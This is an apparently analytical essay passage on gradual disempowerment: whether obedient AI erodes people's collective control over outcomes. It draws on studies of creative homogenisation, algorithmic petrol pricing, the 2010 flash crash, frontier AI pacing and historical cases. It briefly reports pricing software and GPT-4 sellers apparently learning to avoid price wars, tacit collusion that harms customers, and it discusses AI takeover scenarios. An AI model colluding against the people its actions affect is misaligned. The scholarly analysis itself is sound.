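Later work has found the same pattern, though some of the evidence is limited. *Epitome* (2025) repeated the experiment in Chinese with only 31 writers and found that AI made stories 9–11% more similar. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six results and found a large fall in the diversity of ideas. Something similar seems to happen outside writing. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players who improved with feedback from AI but converged on similar opening moves.

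Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out how the loss grows as more people use the same AI. They define diversity as the average difference between two pieces of work picked at random. If a share *x* of people use AI, the diversity of everyone's work is

*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)² *D*₀ + *x*² *D*₁ + 2*x*(1 − *x*) *M*.

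Here *D*₀ is the average difference between two unaided pieces, *D*₁ is the average difference between two pieces made with AI, and *M* is the average difference between an unaided piece and one made with AI. The table shows the result for two values of *M* when *D*₀ is 0.6 and *D*₁ is 0.4.

| Share of people using AI | Diversity if *M* is 0.6 | Diversity if *M* is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 |
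| 20% | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Everyone | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The first users reduce variety only a little, and they even add to it if their work is different enough from everyone else's. Most of the loss comes later. In a large population, no single writer would notice their own contribution to the loss.

Nguyen and colleagues then collected 50 answers for each of eight creative tasks under several ways of working. The answers generally became less diverse as use of AI spread, and diversity fell fastest when people copied the AI's answer. One task asked why the stars might be vanishing one by one. People suggested an artist erasing an illusory world, or aliens draining the stars' energy, while three sample answers from the AI all involved dark matter moving across the galaxy.

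The decline in variety was smaller when the AI drew on a mixture of models or when people could develop ideas with it in smaller steps. An AI company could make those changes by itself, and a writer who wants to stand out can use a different tool. So there is good evidence of a loss of variety, but hardly any evidence that people couldn't reverse it. However, a company may have little reason to try, since its customers pay to improve their own stories rather than to make other people's different.

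### Are scientists studying fewer things?

The evidence from science covers far more people but is weaker evidence of cause and effect. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI as a research tool and found about 311,000. Most of the tools were older kinds of machine learning, not chatbots.

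Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became research project leaders 1.37 years sooner. But when the team mapped papers in 768 dimensions, with similar subjects close together, samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less area than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another.

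Hao and colleagues report that AI work is concentrated where data are plentiful, and that a topic's funding and earlier popularity explain very little of this pattern. They worry that scientists are crowding onto known problems and neglecting questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena.

Their evidence on careers has a common weakness, since ambitious or well-equipped scientists may take up AI first. The advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish that using AI caused it.

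The evidence on topics has a different problem, and it happens to be one of composition. The paper's summary states that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study by 4.63%, but the figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science with and without AI. Papers that use telescopes no doubt cover fewer subjects than papers that don't, yet telescopes did not narrow science. The formula from Nguyen and colleagues gives a rough idea of how little a narrow part can matter to the whole. AI papers made up 0.75% of the total. If they differ from other papers as much as other papers differ among themselves, then a 4.63% loss of variety within that 0.75% reduces the variety of the whole by less than three parts in a million. (The two studies measure variety differently, so this is only an illustration, and AI's share of papers is growing quickly.)

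AI could still narrow science by drawing people away from subjects they would otherwise have studied. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), which covers 227 million works from 46 fields, also found AI-based work concentrated in a few topics. But this again compares one set of papers with another. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links the use of AI to more novelty. Both findings could be true, because papers can each be original and still cluster around the same few subjects.

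The best evidence about what scientists would have done without AI suggests instead that AI can broaden research. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) studied the effects of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, including many that nobody had worked out in a laboratory. It found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Early drug development has not yet shifted in the same direction. AI may well narrow science when it depends on existing data but broaden it when it supplies data that were missing, as AlphaFold did.

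Governments and foundations fund much of this research and could offer more money for neglected subjects. A comparison of published papers can't show whether that would overcome the incentive of faster career advancement.

### Cover letters that no longer distinguish anyone

Hiring is a better case for studying correction, because employers soon noticed a change. On Freelancer.com, a large website for short jobs, workers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on the site from January 2021 to July 2024. In the study, a language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18 on how well it fitted the particular job.

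Before ChatGPT, writing a tailored proposal took a little effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, so employers had good reason to prefer them. Economists call something like this proposal a signal. It reveals a quality that employers can't see, because people who have the quality can send the signal with less effort. AI made tailored proposals easy for everyone to write.

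| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps a worker as much as a clearly better-tailored proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Does tailoring predict a five-star result? | Yes | No |

(The last three figures in the right-hand column are for jobs posted after late March 2024.) Proposals written with the website's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average. Among these proposals, those from workers who spent longer on the application scored *lower*.

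To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert simulated the same market with no written signals. Employers in the simulation hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Workers lost about 4% of the value they got from the market, while employers fared about the same because they paid lower wages for weaker staff. These figures are predictions from a model of the earlier market, not observations from the website.

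*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) came closer to showing causation. The website introduced its AI tool without warning on 19 April 2023, and only for workers on its more expensive plans, so the study could compare workers with and without access. Access made proposals more tailored. It also seemed to raise a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, though that result was fragile. Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back fell by 52%. That figure compares the market before and after the launch, so other changes, such as the release of GPT-4 a month earlier, may have contributed.

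Total interviews, hiring and wages did not detectably change over the following months. If the tool helped its users get replies, those replies would probably have gone to other applicants otherwise. As in the ten-firm example, each worker had a reason to use AI even though its widespread use made proposals less informative.

Employers adapted without anyone organising a response. They put less weight on proposals and more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. Experienced employers reacted most sharply to the change in proposals. The shift prevented some bad hiring but favoured established workers over newcomers, and more than four-fifths of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's later data applied for jobs without ever having been hired on the site.

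The market also has an owner, Freelancer.com. The company already limits how many applications a worker can send each month, and it could tighten that limit or withdraw its AI tool, though it couldn't stop people from using ChatGPT. So the workers together lost a useful signal, but the company could still change the rules. College admissions and ordinary job markets have no single owner who could do the same.

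### Petrol stations that stopped competing so hard

In the petrol market, the people who set the prices gained at their customers' expense. Software that sets petrol prices automatically became widely available in Germany in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to stations' margins, the difference between the price of petrol and its cost to the station.

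Assad and colleagues had no list of which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing behaviour changed abruptly. Most of the changes came at around the time the software spread. Identifying adopters this way may mislabel some stations. Stations may also have adopted the software because they already expected better margins. To deal with that, the researchers used decisions made at the brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions at any one station.

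Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. If the software had simply been better at judging demand, a station with no competitors should have gained too. A working paper by Assad gives the size of the effect as 9% for stations with competition. Where two stations shared a market, margins didn't change if only one of them adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. (The estimates may differ in later versions.)

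The increase appeared only when both stations used the software, so an inspector who tested it at one station while its rival still set prices by hand would have found nothing wrong. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, conclude only that the software may have softened competition. We can't tell from the data whether the programs had learned to avoid price wars, as the GPT-4 sellers did in the laboratory, or whether the stations' owners had wanted that result from the start.

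The owners had no reason to correct higher margins, and a driver can do little if both local stations charge more, so any correction has to come from the authorities. Competition law generally forbids firms to *agree* on prices, but it doesn't usually forbid high prices reached without an agreement. Germany changed its law in 2023 to let its competition authority order remedies in a market that isn't working, even when no firm has broken the rules. Drivers as a group can therefore still seek lower prices through a parliament and a regulator, but this is slow and depends on somebody noticing a difference of perhaps a few cents a litre.

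### The flash crash of 2010

Automated trading visibly disrupted the American stock market on 6 May 2010. Within minutes that afternoon, share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. Some shares briefly traded for a penny, and others for $100,000.

The two main US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account that September. To protect itself against a fall in share prices, a large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The investor set the program to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast automated traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded over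 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their own holdings.

This created a loop. If 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 9,000. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 200,000, the program sells 18,000, even though no new buyers have arrived.

Others have disputed how much the sale mattered. The exchange where it took place defended the investor's trading, and a trader in London later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that day. Investigators can reconstruct the afternoon in great detail, but they can't test what would have happened without one of the participants.

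The selling program was obedient only in the sense that it followed its instructions to the letter. The investor presumably didn't want to sell into a collapsing market, and a more intelligent assistant might have paused to ask. Better AI could have helped there, but it would have helped less with the fast traders' programs, which already served their owners well by getting rid of risky contracts within seconds.

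That afternoon, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices there began to recover. After the market closed, the stock exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from the shares' prices before the plunge. By June, regulators had approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. They later banned the placeholder offers that had produced the one-cent trades, and from 2013 they replaced the pauses with moving limits on the price of each share.

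On one turbulent day in August 2015, the new rules caused more than 1,200 halts, which made some funds harder to price, and officials had to revise them. But people had regained collective control after the fact by noticing a bad outcome that hardly anyone wanted, agreeing on what to do about it and making every trader comply.

Several things made this possible. Every trade went through a small number of exchanges that kept detailed records. Regulators already had legal authority over the exchanges, and most of the firms involved wanted an orderly market. The worst trades could also be canceled, so the mistake didn't have to be permanent.

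### The race to build more capable AI

The companies that build the most advanced AI have no equivalent of a stock exchange's power to halt trading. Each gains customers and investment by releasing a better model sooner, and each can use its existing AI to help build the next one. If that AI is obedient, it helps the company go faster. Together, the companies develop AI at a pace that some of the participants say is too fast.

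Fortune (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when companies develop AI above a given capability level, in one country or internationally.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, while continuing smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

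Nobody will be able to check this forecast against a world in which Anthropic carried on, but a simple example shows why a delay at one company might achieve so little. Suppose three companies would reach some dangerous capability after 300, 310 and 320 days. If only the leader waits 42 days, the second company gets there first, on day 310, so the capability arrives just 10 days later than it would have. If the second company were 2 days behind the leader, the delay would be only 2 days. If all three companies wait 42 days, the capability arrives the full 42 days later.

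Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic floated a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. The leading companies would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Fudan University's account of a pause proposal also argues for acting together, because a company that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer.

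It is hard to tell whether the companies are trapped or want to win. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician whom Scientific American interviewed, doubted that Anthropic's call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Until someone offers a binding agreement, a company that would slow down if its rivals did behaves the same as one that only claims it would. Anthropic's delay is some evidence of sincerity because the company loses time, but six weeks is short, and a company might accept that delay for the sake of its reputation or its own security.

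On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

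These measures are meant to improve how each company supervises itself, which mainly strengthens individual control. They don't limit how fast anyone trains a model, but they could help with pacing later, because a company is more likely to slow down if an independent auditor can confirm that its rivals have done the same. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September that earlier, temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the whole frontier needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

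The companies can't easily arrange a delay among themselves, because the competition laws that stop petrol stations from agreeing on prices also make it risky for rival AI companies to agree on release dates. A government could require the delay instead, and the AI Futures Project suggests it may be good to start with rules inside the United States. Those rules would cover all six companies that made the December commitments, but not developers in China. The American companies would therefore object to a national pause for the same reason that a single company objects to pausing alone, although a rival many months behind gives them more time than one days behind.

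## Evidence from history: did humanity ever control outcomes?

One objection to the worry about losing control is that if humanity never controlled how technology and culture developed, obedient AI can't take that control away. Rivalry drove new technology long before AI. Nobody chose industrialisation, but mill owners who bought machines undersold those who didn't, and states with factories defeated states without them. The nuclear arms race, which nobody chose either, left the United States and the Soviet Union with tens of thousands of warheads each. David Duvenaud, who wrote the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit and others, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that no one ever held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. Nor did anyone vote for modern culture, with its big cities, small families and evenings in front of screens.

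### Hanson's river and Winner's machines

The economist Robin Hanson puts this view bluntly in *No One Rules The World*, writing that "mostly, no one has been driving the tech train." He gave 79 talks about his book *The Age of Em*, which forecasts a strange future economy, and listeners often objected that such a future couldn't happen because most people wouldn't want it. Hanson thinks they were treating social outcomes as a weighted average of what individuals want. When he asked what would stop an unpopular future, the most common answer was a revolution. He replies that revolutions are rare and often fail, and that majorities already dislike many features of the present world. He adds that new technology has mostly appeared whenever somebody somewhere wanted it enough.

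Hanson's *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much* compares humanity to someone clinging to a log in a fast, murky river at night. That person should look for rocks and work out which nearby spots are within reach, rather than waste time deciding which river would be nicest. Hanson also makes the much stronger claim that today's world is very nearly what it would have been if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it.

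A reader of Hanson's *Look Hard Then Steer Slightly* suggested considering that claim by asking whether the year 2000 would always look roughly the same if history were rerun from 1900. Nobody can run that experiment, but the division of Korea comes fairly close for one country. In August 1945, two American officers chose the 38th parallel as the boundary between the Soviet and American zones. People on either side had shared a language and a government. South Korea's central bank now estimates that income per person is nearly 30 times as high in the South as in the North.

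Decisions clearly mattered to how Koreans live, so Hanson's claim is too strong at the scale of a country and a lifetime. It is more plausible for technology, since both Koreas built factories, electricity grids and large modern armies, and it is hard to imagine a twentieth century in which neither did. Korea is also a poor example of collective control, because Koreans had no say in where the dividing line went.

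The political theorist Langdon Winner had explored the same theme decades earlier in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He complained that studies of a new technology nearly always ended by announcing that mankind must now decide whether to use it for good or evil. "Poor mankind," he commented, since the experts had left it with the problem but no idea how to decide. He also described "reverse adaptation", in which, as Mars Hill Audio summarises it, people adjust their ends to match the technical means available. For example, a school that buys a machine for marking multiple-choice tests may end up teaching whatever fits into such tests, in which case it still meets its goals, but the machine's limits have shaped them.

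Winner wanted people to examine technologies much more closely instead of giving up. The examination might include dismantling some of them, and its purpose was to learn what people had come to depend on. Readers could take Hanson's river metaphor as a reason either to give up or to examine technologies more closely.

### From "never in control" to "AI changes little"

The objection runs together a claim about the past and a conclusion about the future. Written out, it looks like this:

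1. Humanity has never had collective control over large outcomes.
2. Obedient AI can't take away control that humanity never had.
3. So obedient AI takes away no collective control over large outcomes.
4. So obedient AI makes little difference to how things turn out for people.

Claim 3 follows from the first two, but claim 4 doesn't follow from claim 3. Bus passengers don't control the bus, but they still depend on the driver staying in it. World life expectancy roughly doubled during the twentieth century, so events went quite well for people in at least one important respect. If collective control doesn't explain this, something else does, and claim 4 also has to assume that AI will leave that other cause in place.

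One candidate is variety. Chin and colleagues concede most of claim 1, observing that humanity has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge from markets, culture and competition between ideas. They attribute its resilience partly to its many parts failing in different ways at different times, as when one country's harvest fails and another's doesn't. That variety would shrink if most governments and firms came to rely on the same few AI models, which would be a serious change even if nobody had ever controlled outcomes.

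The objection also doesn't support the inference from obedient AI to human control. Looms, steam engines and rifles mostly did what their owners wanted. If people nevertheless lacked control over industrialisation and the wars that followed, then control over individual machines didn't give them control over events. Anyone who accepts Hanson's account of the past should therefore doubt line 4 of the inference, about how separate powers combine. His account is still a reason to be less alarmed that the inference fails.

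### How many people have to agree?

Whether claim 1 is true depends on what counts as control. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing the ability to meaningfully influence the state and direction of civilisation. By that standard people are not disempowered now, since they have some influence. But one participant in an online discussion of the subject complained that nobody had defined the control people supposedly have now, and proposed testing it by the size of the group that wants something.

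One extreme view is that whatever humanity unanimously chooses will happen. The participant thought this a bit overstated, and argued that versions requiring less than unanimity are already false. In a liberal democracy, a majority that wants a particular company to switch off a data centre can't reliably make it do so, because the company has legal protections. Even a supermajority couldn't count on succeeding, certainly not quickly. Companies already ignore laws and power is already concentrated, so critics of the disempowerment thesis could reasonably ask what AI adds.

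Another participant replied that supermajorities can usually get their way if they care enough. If most voters want something badly, most members of Congress have a reason to pass a law. A supermajority could fail because it contains few powerful people, but that would show only that power is unevenly divided among humans, not that humans as a whole lack it. The first participant answered that most humans would still have lost control, and that the powerful and the powerless don't always want the same things.

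American constitutional amendments provide evidence both for and against the view that people have controlled outcomes. In 1971 the states ratified a lower voting age 100 days after Congress proposed it. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed women equal rights under the law, passed the House by 354 votes to 24 and the Senate by 84 to 8, but only 35 of the required 38 states ratified it before the deadline.

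Unanimity is a poor test of whether humanity is in control because people with obedient AI would nearly always pass it, even if they had little say day to day. A simple majority is too strict a test because constitutions deliberately prevent 51% of voters from closing a business overnight, and people may have chosen that restriction together.

It is more useful to ask how people's control over outcomes changes over time. Suppose 70% of a country's citizens, if they cared enough, could close a data centre within two years today. If in 2040 it took 90% of them ten years, they would have lost a good deal of control. People who disagree about whether the citizens are "in control" today could still agree on this measure of the loss.

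### Do governments follow public opinion?

In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known attempt to measure how much citizens influence American national policy. Using 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002, they compared what the government did with the views of middle-income citizens, affluent citizens and organised interest groups. Once they had accounted for the affluent and the interest groups, the views of middle-income citizens made almost no difference to the outcome. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

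J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the data and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%. Another critic, Omar Bashir, also reanalysed the data and found that the two groups won about equally often when they disagreed. He argued that the original method could miss influence that average citizens had.

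Counting wins doesn't fully answer Gilens and Page, who described a "democracy by coincidence" in which ordinary people get what they want because richer people want it too. Someone who wins only by agreeing with the powerful doesn't control the result. But the near-even split on the disputed questions suggests that average citizens didn't win only by coincidence, or at least that the affluent didn't simply dictate the results.

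The figures therefore don't show whether the public controls policy. They also cover only the United States, where a law can be blocked at an unusually large number of points. Even if Gilens and Page were entirely right, power would be concentrated among a group of people, whereas according to claim 1 nobody controls the largest outcomes.

### Two outcomes that people brought about on purpose

Claim 1 is false if "never" is taken literally, because people deliberately eradicated smallpox. In 1967, the disease was infecting at least 10 million people a year and killing about 2 million. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign that year, after its member states approved the budget by only two votes. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War. Health workers searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one, rather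 than relying only on mass vaccination. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

This counts as collective control, since the outcome would have been different if a few delegates had voted the other way. But smallpox was well suited to eradication because it infected only humans, caused an obvious rash and could be prevented with a cheap vaccine that survived hot weather. The same organisation launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 and abandoned that goal in 1969. Even with smallpox, people had a vaccine from 1796 but took about 170 years to organise its use everywhere.

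The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer needed more cooperation, because each country could gain by leaving the sacrifice to others. Governments dealt with this partly by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Suppose a country saves 3 by staying out but loses 0.1 in trade for each country that has joined. It does better to join once more than 30 others have. From 1990, a fund also helped poorer countries with the cost. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals covered.

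When scientists noticed in 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. This was a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening on a global scale. It too had favourable conditions, since substitutes became available and a few companies made most of the chemicals. Efforts to control climate change, where those conditions are largely missing, have been much less successful.

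These two cases show that humanity can succeed, which is enough to refute the most sweeping form of the objection. But they were chosen because they are famous, so we can't use them to estimate how often humanity succeeds.

### Why institutions needed people

Kulveit and colleagues can accept that people have had little power to steer outcomes. Their reply rests on implicit alignment, the protection people had because institutions couldn't function without them. No one had to plan this protection. States needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and firms needed workers and customers. Ideas spread only if people repeated them, so a belief that killed its believers tended to die out.

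Duvenaud told Wiblin that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because those states needed them, and that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argued that competition favoured countries that educated people and gave them political rights, because those countries had better armies and more productive economies. A government that needs people at work also has to let them move around and do business without constantly asking permission.

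As a toy model, suppose a purely selfish ruler spends *g* on schools and health, and collects 20√*g* in taxes from the healthier, better-educated workers. The ruler keeps 20√*g* − *g*, which is largest when *g* is 100. If AI then takes over most of the work, so that the same spending raises only a fraction *a* of the old taxes, the ruler's best choice is *g* = 100*a*².

| Share of the old taxes that people still produce | What the selfish ruler spends on people |
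|---|---|
| All | 100 |
| Half | 25 |
| One tenth | 1 |

Income from AI doesn't appear in the formula. The ruler may collect 4,000 from AI companies and still spend 1 on people, since spending more on them brings in nothing extra. But few rulers are purely selfish. One who gave away 5% of that 4,000, out of kindness or fear of riots, would spend 200, twice as much as before. The model therefore predicts that rulers will lose a reason to look after people, but not that people's lives will necessarily get worse.

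The need for soldiers has sometimes protected people more directly. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. Obedient machines would have carried out the order if their principal intended it, so greater obedience would have removed a check on power in this case.

Being needed is not enough, though. Enslaved people in the American South were enormously valuable to the economy, and their owners treated them brutally. People benefit from being needed when they can withhold what others need, and slavery existed to prevent that. After the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, labour was scarce everywhere. Workers in England won higher wages, while landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually bound peasants more tightly to the land.

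States that depended on their people could still do them terrible harm. China's government depended on its peasants for grain and labour, yet its policies caused a famine from 1959 to 1961 that killed tens of millions of them. Its leaders retreated once the harvests had collapsed, which is roughly what implicit alignment predicts. But if there was a limit to how far the state could drift from its people's interests, it didn't prevent one of the worst famines in history. Kulveit and colleagues need only claim that having no limit would be worse.

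### What oil states show

Governments funded by oil come closest to a test, because selling oil abroad reduces their need for taxpayers and workers. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross reported that oil exporters tended to be less democratic than similar countries without oil. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods but found that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen answered that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took over oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies.

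Particular countries fit the theory to very different degrees:

- **Equatorial Guinea** became one of the richest countries in Africa per person after it found oil, but most of its people remained poor.
- **Kuwait** gives its citizens free health care, free education and a good chance of a government job. In 2024 its emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.
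- **Norway** was a prosperous democracy before it found oil, and it still is one. It saves most of the income in a public fund.

Kuwait's history suggests that people can lose political influence and still keep their material comforts. Norway's suggests that a state that comes to depend less on its citizens' taxes will not necessarily turn against them, at least if it already has strong institutions. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but the benefits go mainly to citizens. This is the opposite of what we would expect if states looked after whoever they needed.

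Oil states also depend on people more than a fully automated state would, because their rulers still need human police, officials and engineers, as well as foreign buyers. So Norway's success is less reassuring than it seems, and the Gulf monarchies might not stay generous if machines could also do the policing. The evidence from oil suggests that when a state no longer needs its citizens' work, their political influence weakens more reliably than their standard of living falls.

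Defenders of obedient AI answer that people won't have to rely on a ruler's generosity, because they can own shares in the AI economy. One critic replied to Davidson that wages provide a safety net that shares don't, because a worker who loses their savings can go back to work, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Davidson pointed out that property already depends entirely on the state's protection. He is right, but people have more leverage over the state when they are needed for other reasons.

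### How kings lost their power

Kulveit has used kings to suggest how rulers might lose control without anyone disobeying them. In an online reply to Davidson, he described Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, as the descendant of organisations that have collected customs since the thirteenth century. Kings once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money. Taxes are still collected in the king's name, but he has almost no influence over them. Kulveit suspects that the heads of states and large companies are often more like servants of their institutions than principals.

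Another participant objected that kings did not lose power subtly or seamlessly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded in 1649. James II defied it and lost his throne in 1688. Louis XVI was guillotined in 1793, and later monarchs could see what might happen if they resisted. If kings are the right comparison, AI systems would have to overthrow some governments by force before the rest gave way peacefully. That is the older story of AI takeover, and it requires disobedient AI.

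The objection is right about the seventeenth century, but the British monarchy lost most of its remaining power without battles, over more than a century, after violence had settled who would win a confrontation. No monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708, and none has dismissed a prime minister against the wishes of the House of Commons since 1834.

Charles I ruled without Parliament for 11 years, but had to recall it in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots. That need allowed Parliament to resist him. A king with an oil field, or with taxes on an automated economy and an army of obedient machines, might never have recalled it. English history gives only mixed support for Kulveit's idea of a quiet loss of control, but it is good evidence for his claim that people have leverage when they are needed.

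Duvenaud prefers the example of the English aristocracy. It owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, and it could see the new factories going up. Yet he says it mostly missed out on the new wealth. The decline was slower than this suggests. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that more than half of the very richest people in Britain were still landowners until about 1880. Some owned land that had coal under it or cities growing on it. Owning the right assets protected a small, well-organised class for about a century, which is encouraging for people who hope to live on capital. However, the new industrialists still needed land and labour from other humans. Duvenaud also admits he has no conclusive story about how people would lose their share.

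### When competition overrides choice

These cases conflict less than they seem to once we ask what would have happened to anyone who held back. The political scientist Allan Dafoe examined this in a 2015 paper on technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes society whatever people want. He argued that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they study. Someone studying how one town adopted electric light will find arguments, accidents and choices, while someone comparing continents over centuries will find that nearly everyone ended up with it.

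He called the mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Societies can organise themselves in many ways, but rivals conquer, outcompete or frighten the ones that fall behind, so over time only a narrow range of arrangements remains. Milner and Solstad argue similarly in *Technological Change and the International System* that leaders push harder to speed up the adoption of technology when competition among states is more intense, because they want to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion.

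| Case | Would holding back have left people exposed to rivals? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Yes, since farmers could feed many more people on the same land | It displaced foraging almost everywhere, although many early farmers were shorter and sicker than foragers |
| Guns in Japan after 1600 | Hardly, while the country was unified and mostly closed to foreigners | The government restricted their manufacture for two centuries, then rearmed after American warships arrived in 1853 |
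| Ozone-damaging chemicals | No | Countries phased them out |
| Nuclear weapons | Often | Nine countries have them, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 |

Nuclear weapons are the most instructive case, because states did exercise some choice under severe competition. Many of the countries that could have built a bomb were allies of one that already had it, so going without was less dangerous for them. The superpowers were unwilling to give up their weapons, but they negotiated reductions. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

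*No True Scotland* collects cases of premodern societies that took surprisingly different technological paths, and argues that more paths were open than we tend to assume. This fits Dafoe's mechanism, because societies that rarely met put little pressure on one another and so had more room to differ. The mechanism also implies that these cases are a poor guide to a world in which companies and governments can copy a rival's new AI model within months.

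Competition therefore overrides choice when holding back hurts those who do it, rivals can exploit the delay, and no authority or agreement binds them all. AI looks likely to meet these conditions in more areas of life than ozone-damaging chemicals did. But people can sometimes change these conditions, as they did by attaching trade restrictions to the Montreal Protocol.

### What survives of the objection

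Hanson's view holds up best for the spread of powerful technologies over centuries, among rivals with no authority above them. Humanity was not in control of its course before AI, though critics of obedient AI sometimes write as if it had been. They would do better to say that AI threatens the limited influence people have, along with protections that never depended on anyone being in control.

The same view fails when it is stretched to cover every outcome, and believing it could be harmful. Dotson (2015) discusses the antidemocratic slant of technological determinism and how citizens come to see certain technologies as unavoidable. If enough delegates had considered smallpox unavoidable in 1966, the two-vote margin could easily have disappeared. *The Choice Transition* argues, more accurately, that people can't yet coordinate well enough to fully choose their path but aren't blind either.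 Its argument also suggests that a civilisation slowly learning to steer can lose the chance to learn, even if it never had control, and claim 2 overlooks that loss.

The conclusion that AI changes little depends on people remaining protected after institutions stop needing their work. History can't establish that they would, because nearly every institution studied ran on human labour. Norway's example makes the conclusion possible, but it is unsafe to assume given what happened in Equatorial Guinea.

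Hanson's own image is a reason not to be relaxed about it. His swimmer can't choose the river and can move only a few metres to either side before reaching the next rock, but needs those few metres to avoid it.

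## Whether obedient AI would help people coordinate

Defenders of obedient AI expect it to let people steer events better than they ever have. An assistant could foresee a bad collective result, warn its principal, and negotiate with other people's assistants to avoid it. If assistants did this, obedience would make the missing premise (line 4 of the inference) true, because the assistants each person controls would also help people choose outcomes together.

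### The case for AI advisers

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the American and Chinese leaders and the heads of the top AI companies could fairly easily make a deal if truthful AI told them they were about to lose their power. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate the companies, and AI could help everyone reach and keep agreements. The leaders would also face the same choice repeatedly, so each could punish a betrayal in the next round, much as rival pricing agents can keep prices high without communicating. If all else failed, he suggests, they could retreat to a bunker while their AI delegates competed, and later take charge of whatever the delegates had won.

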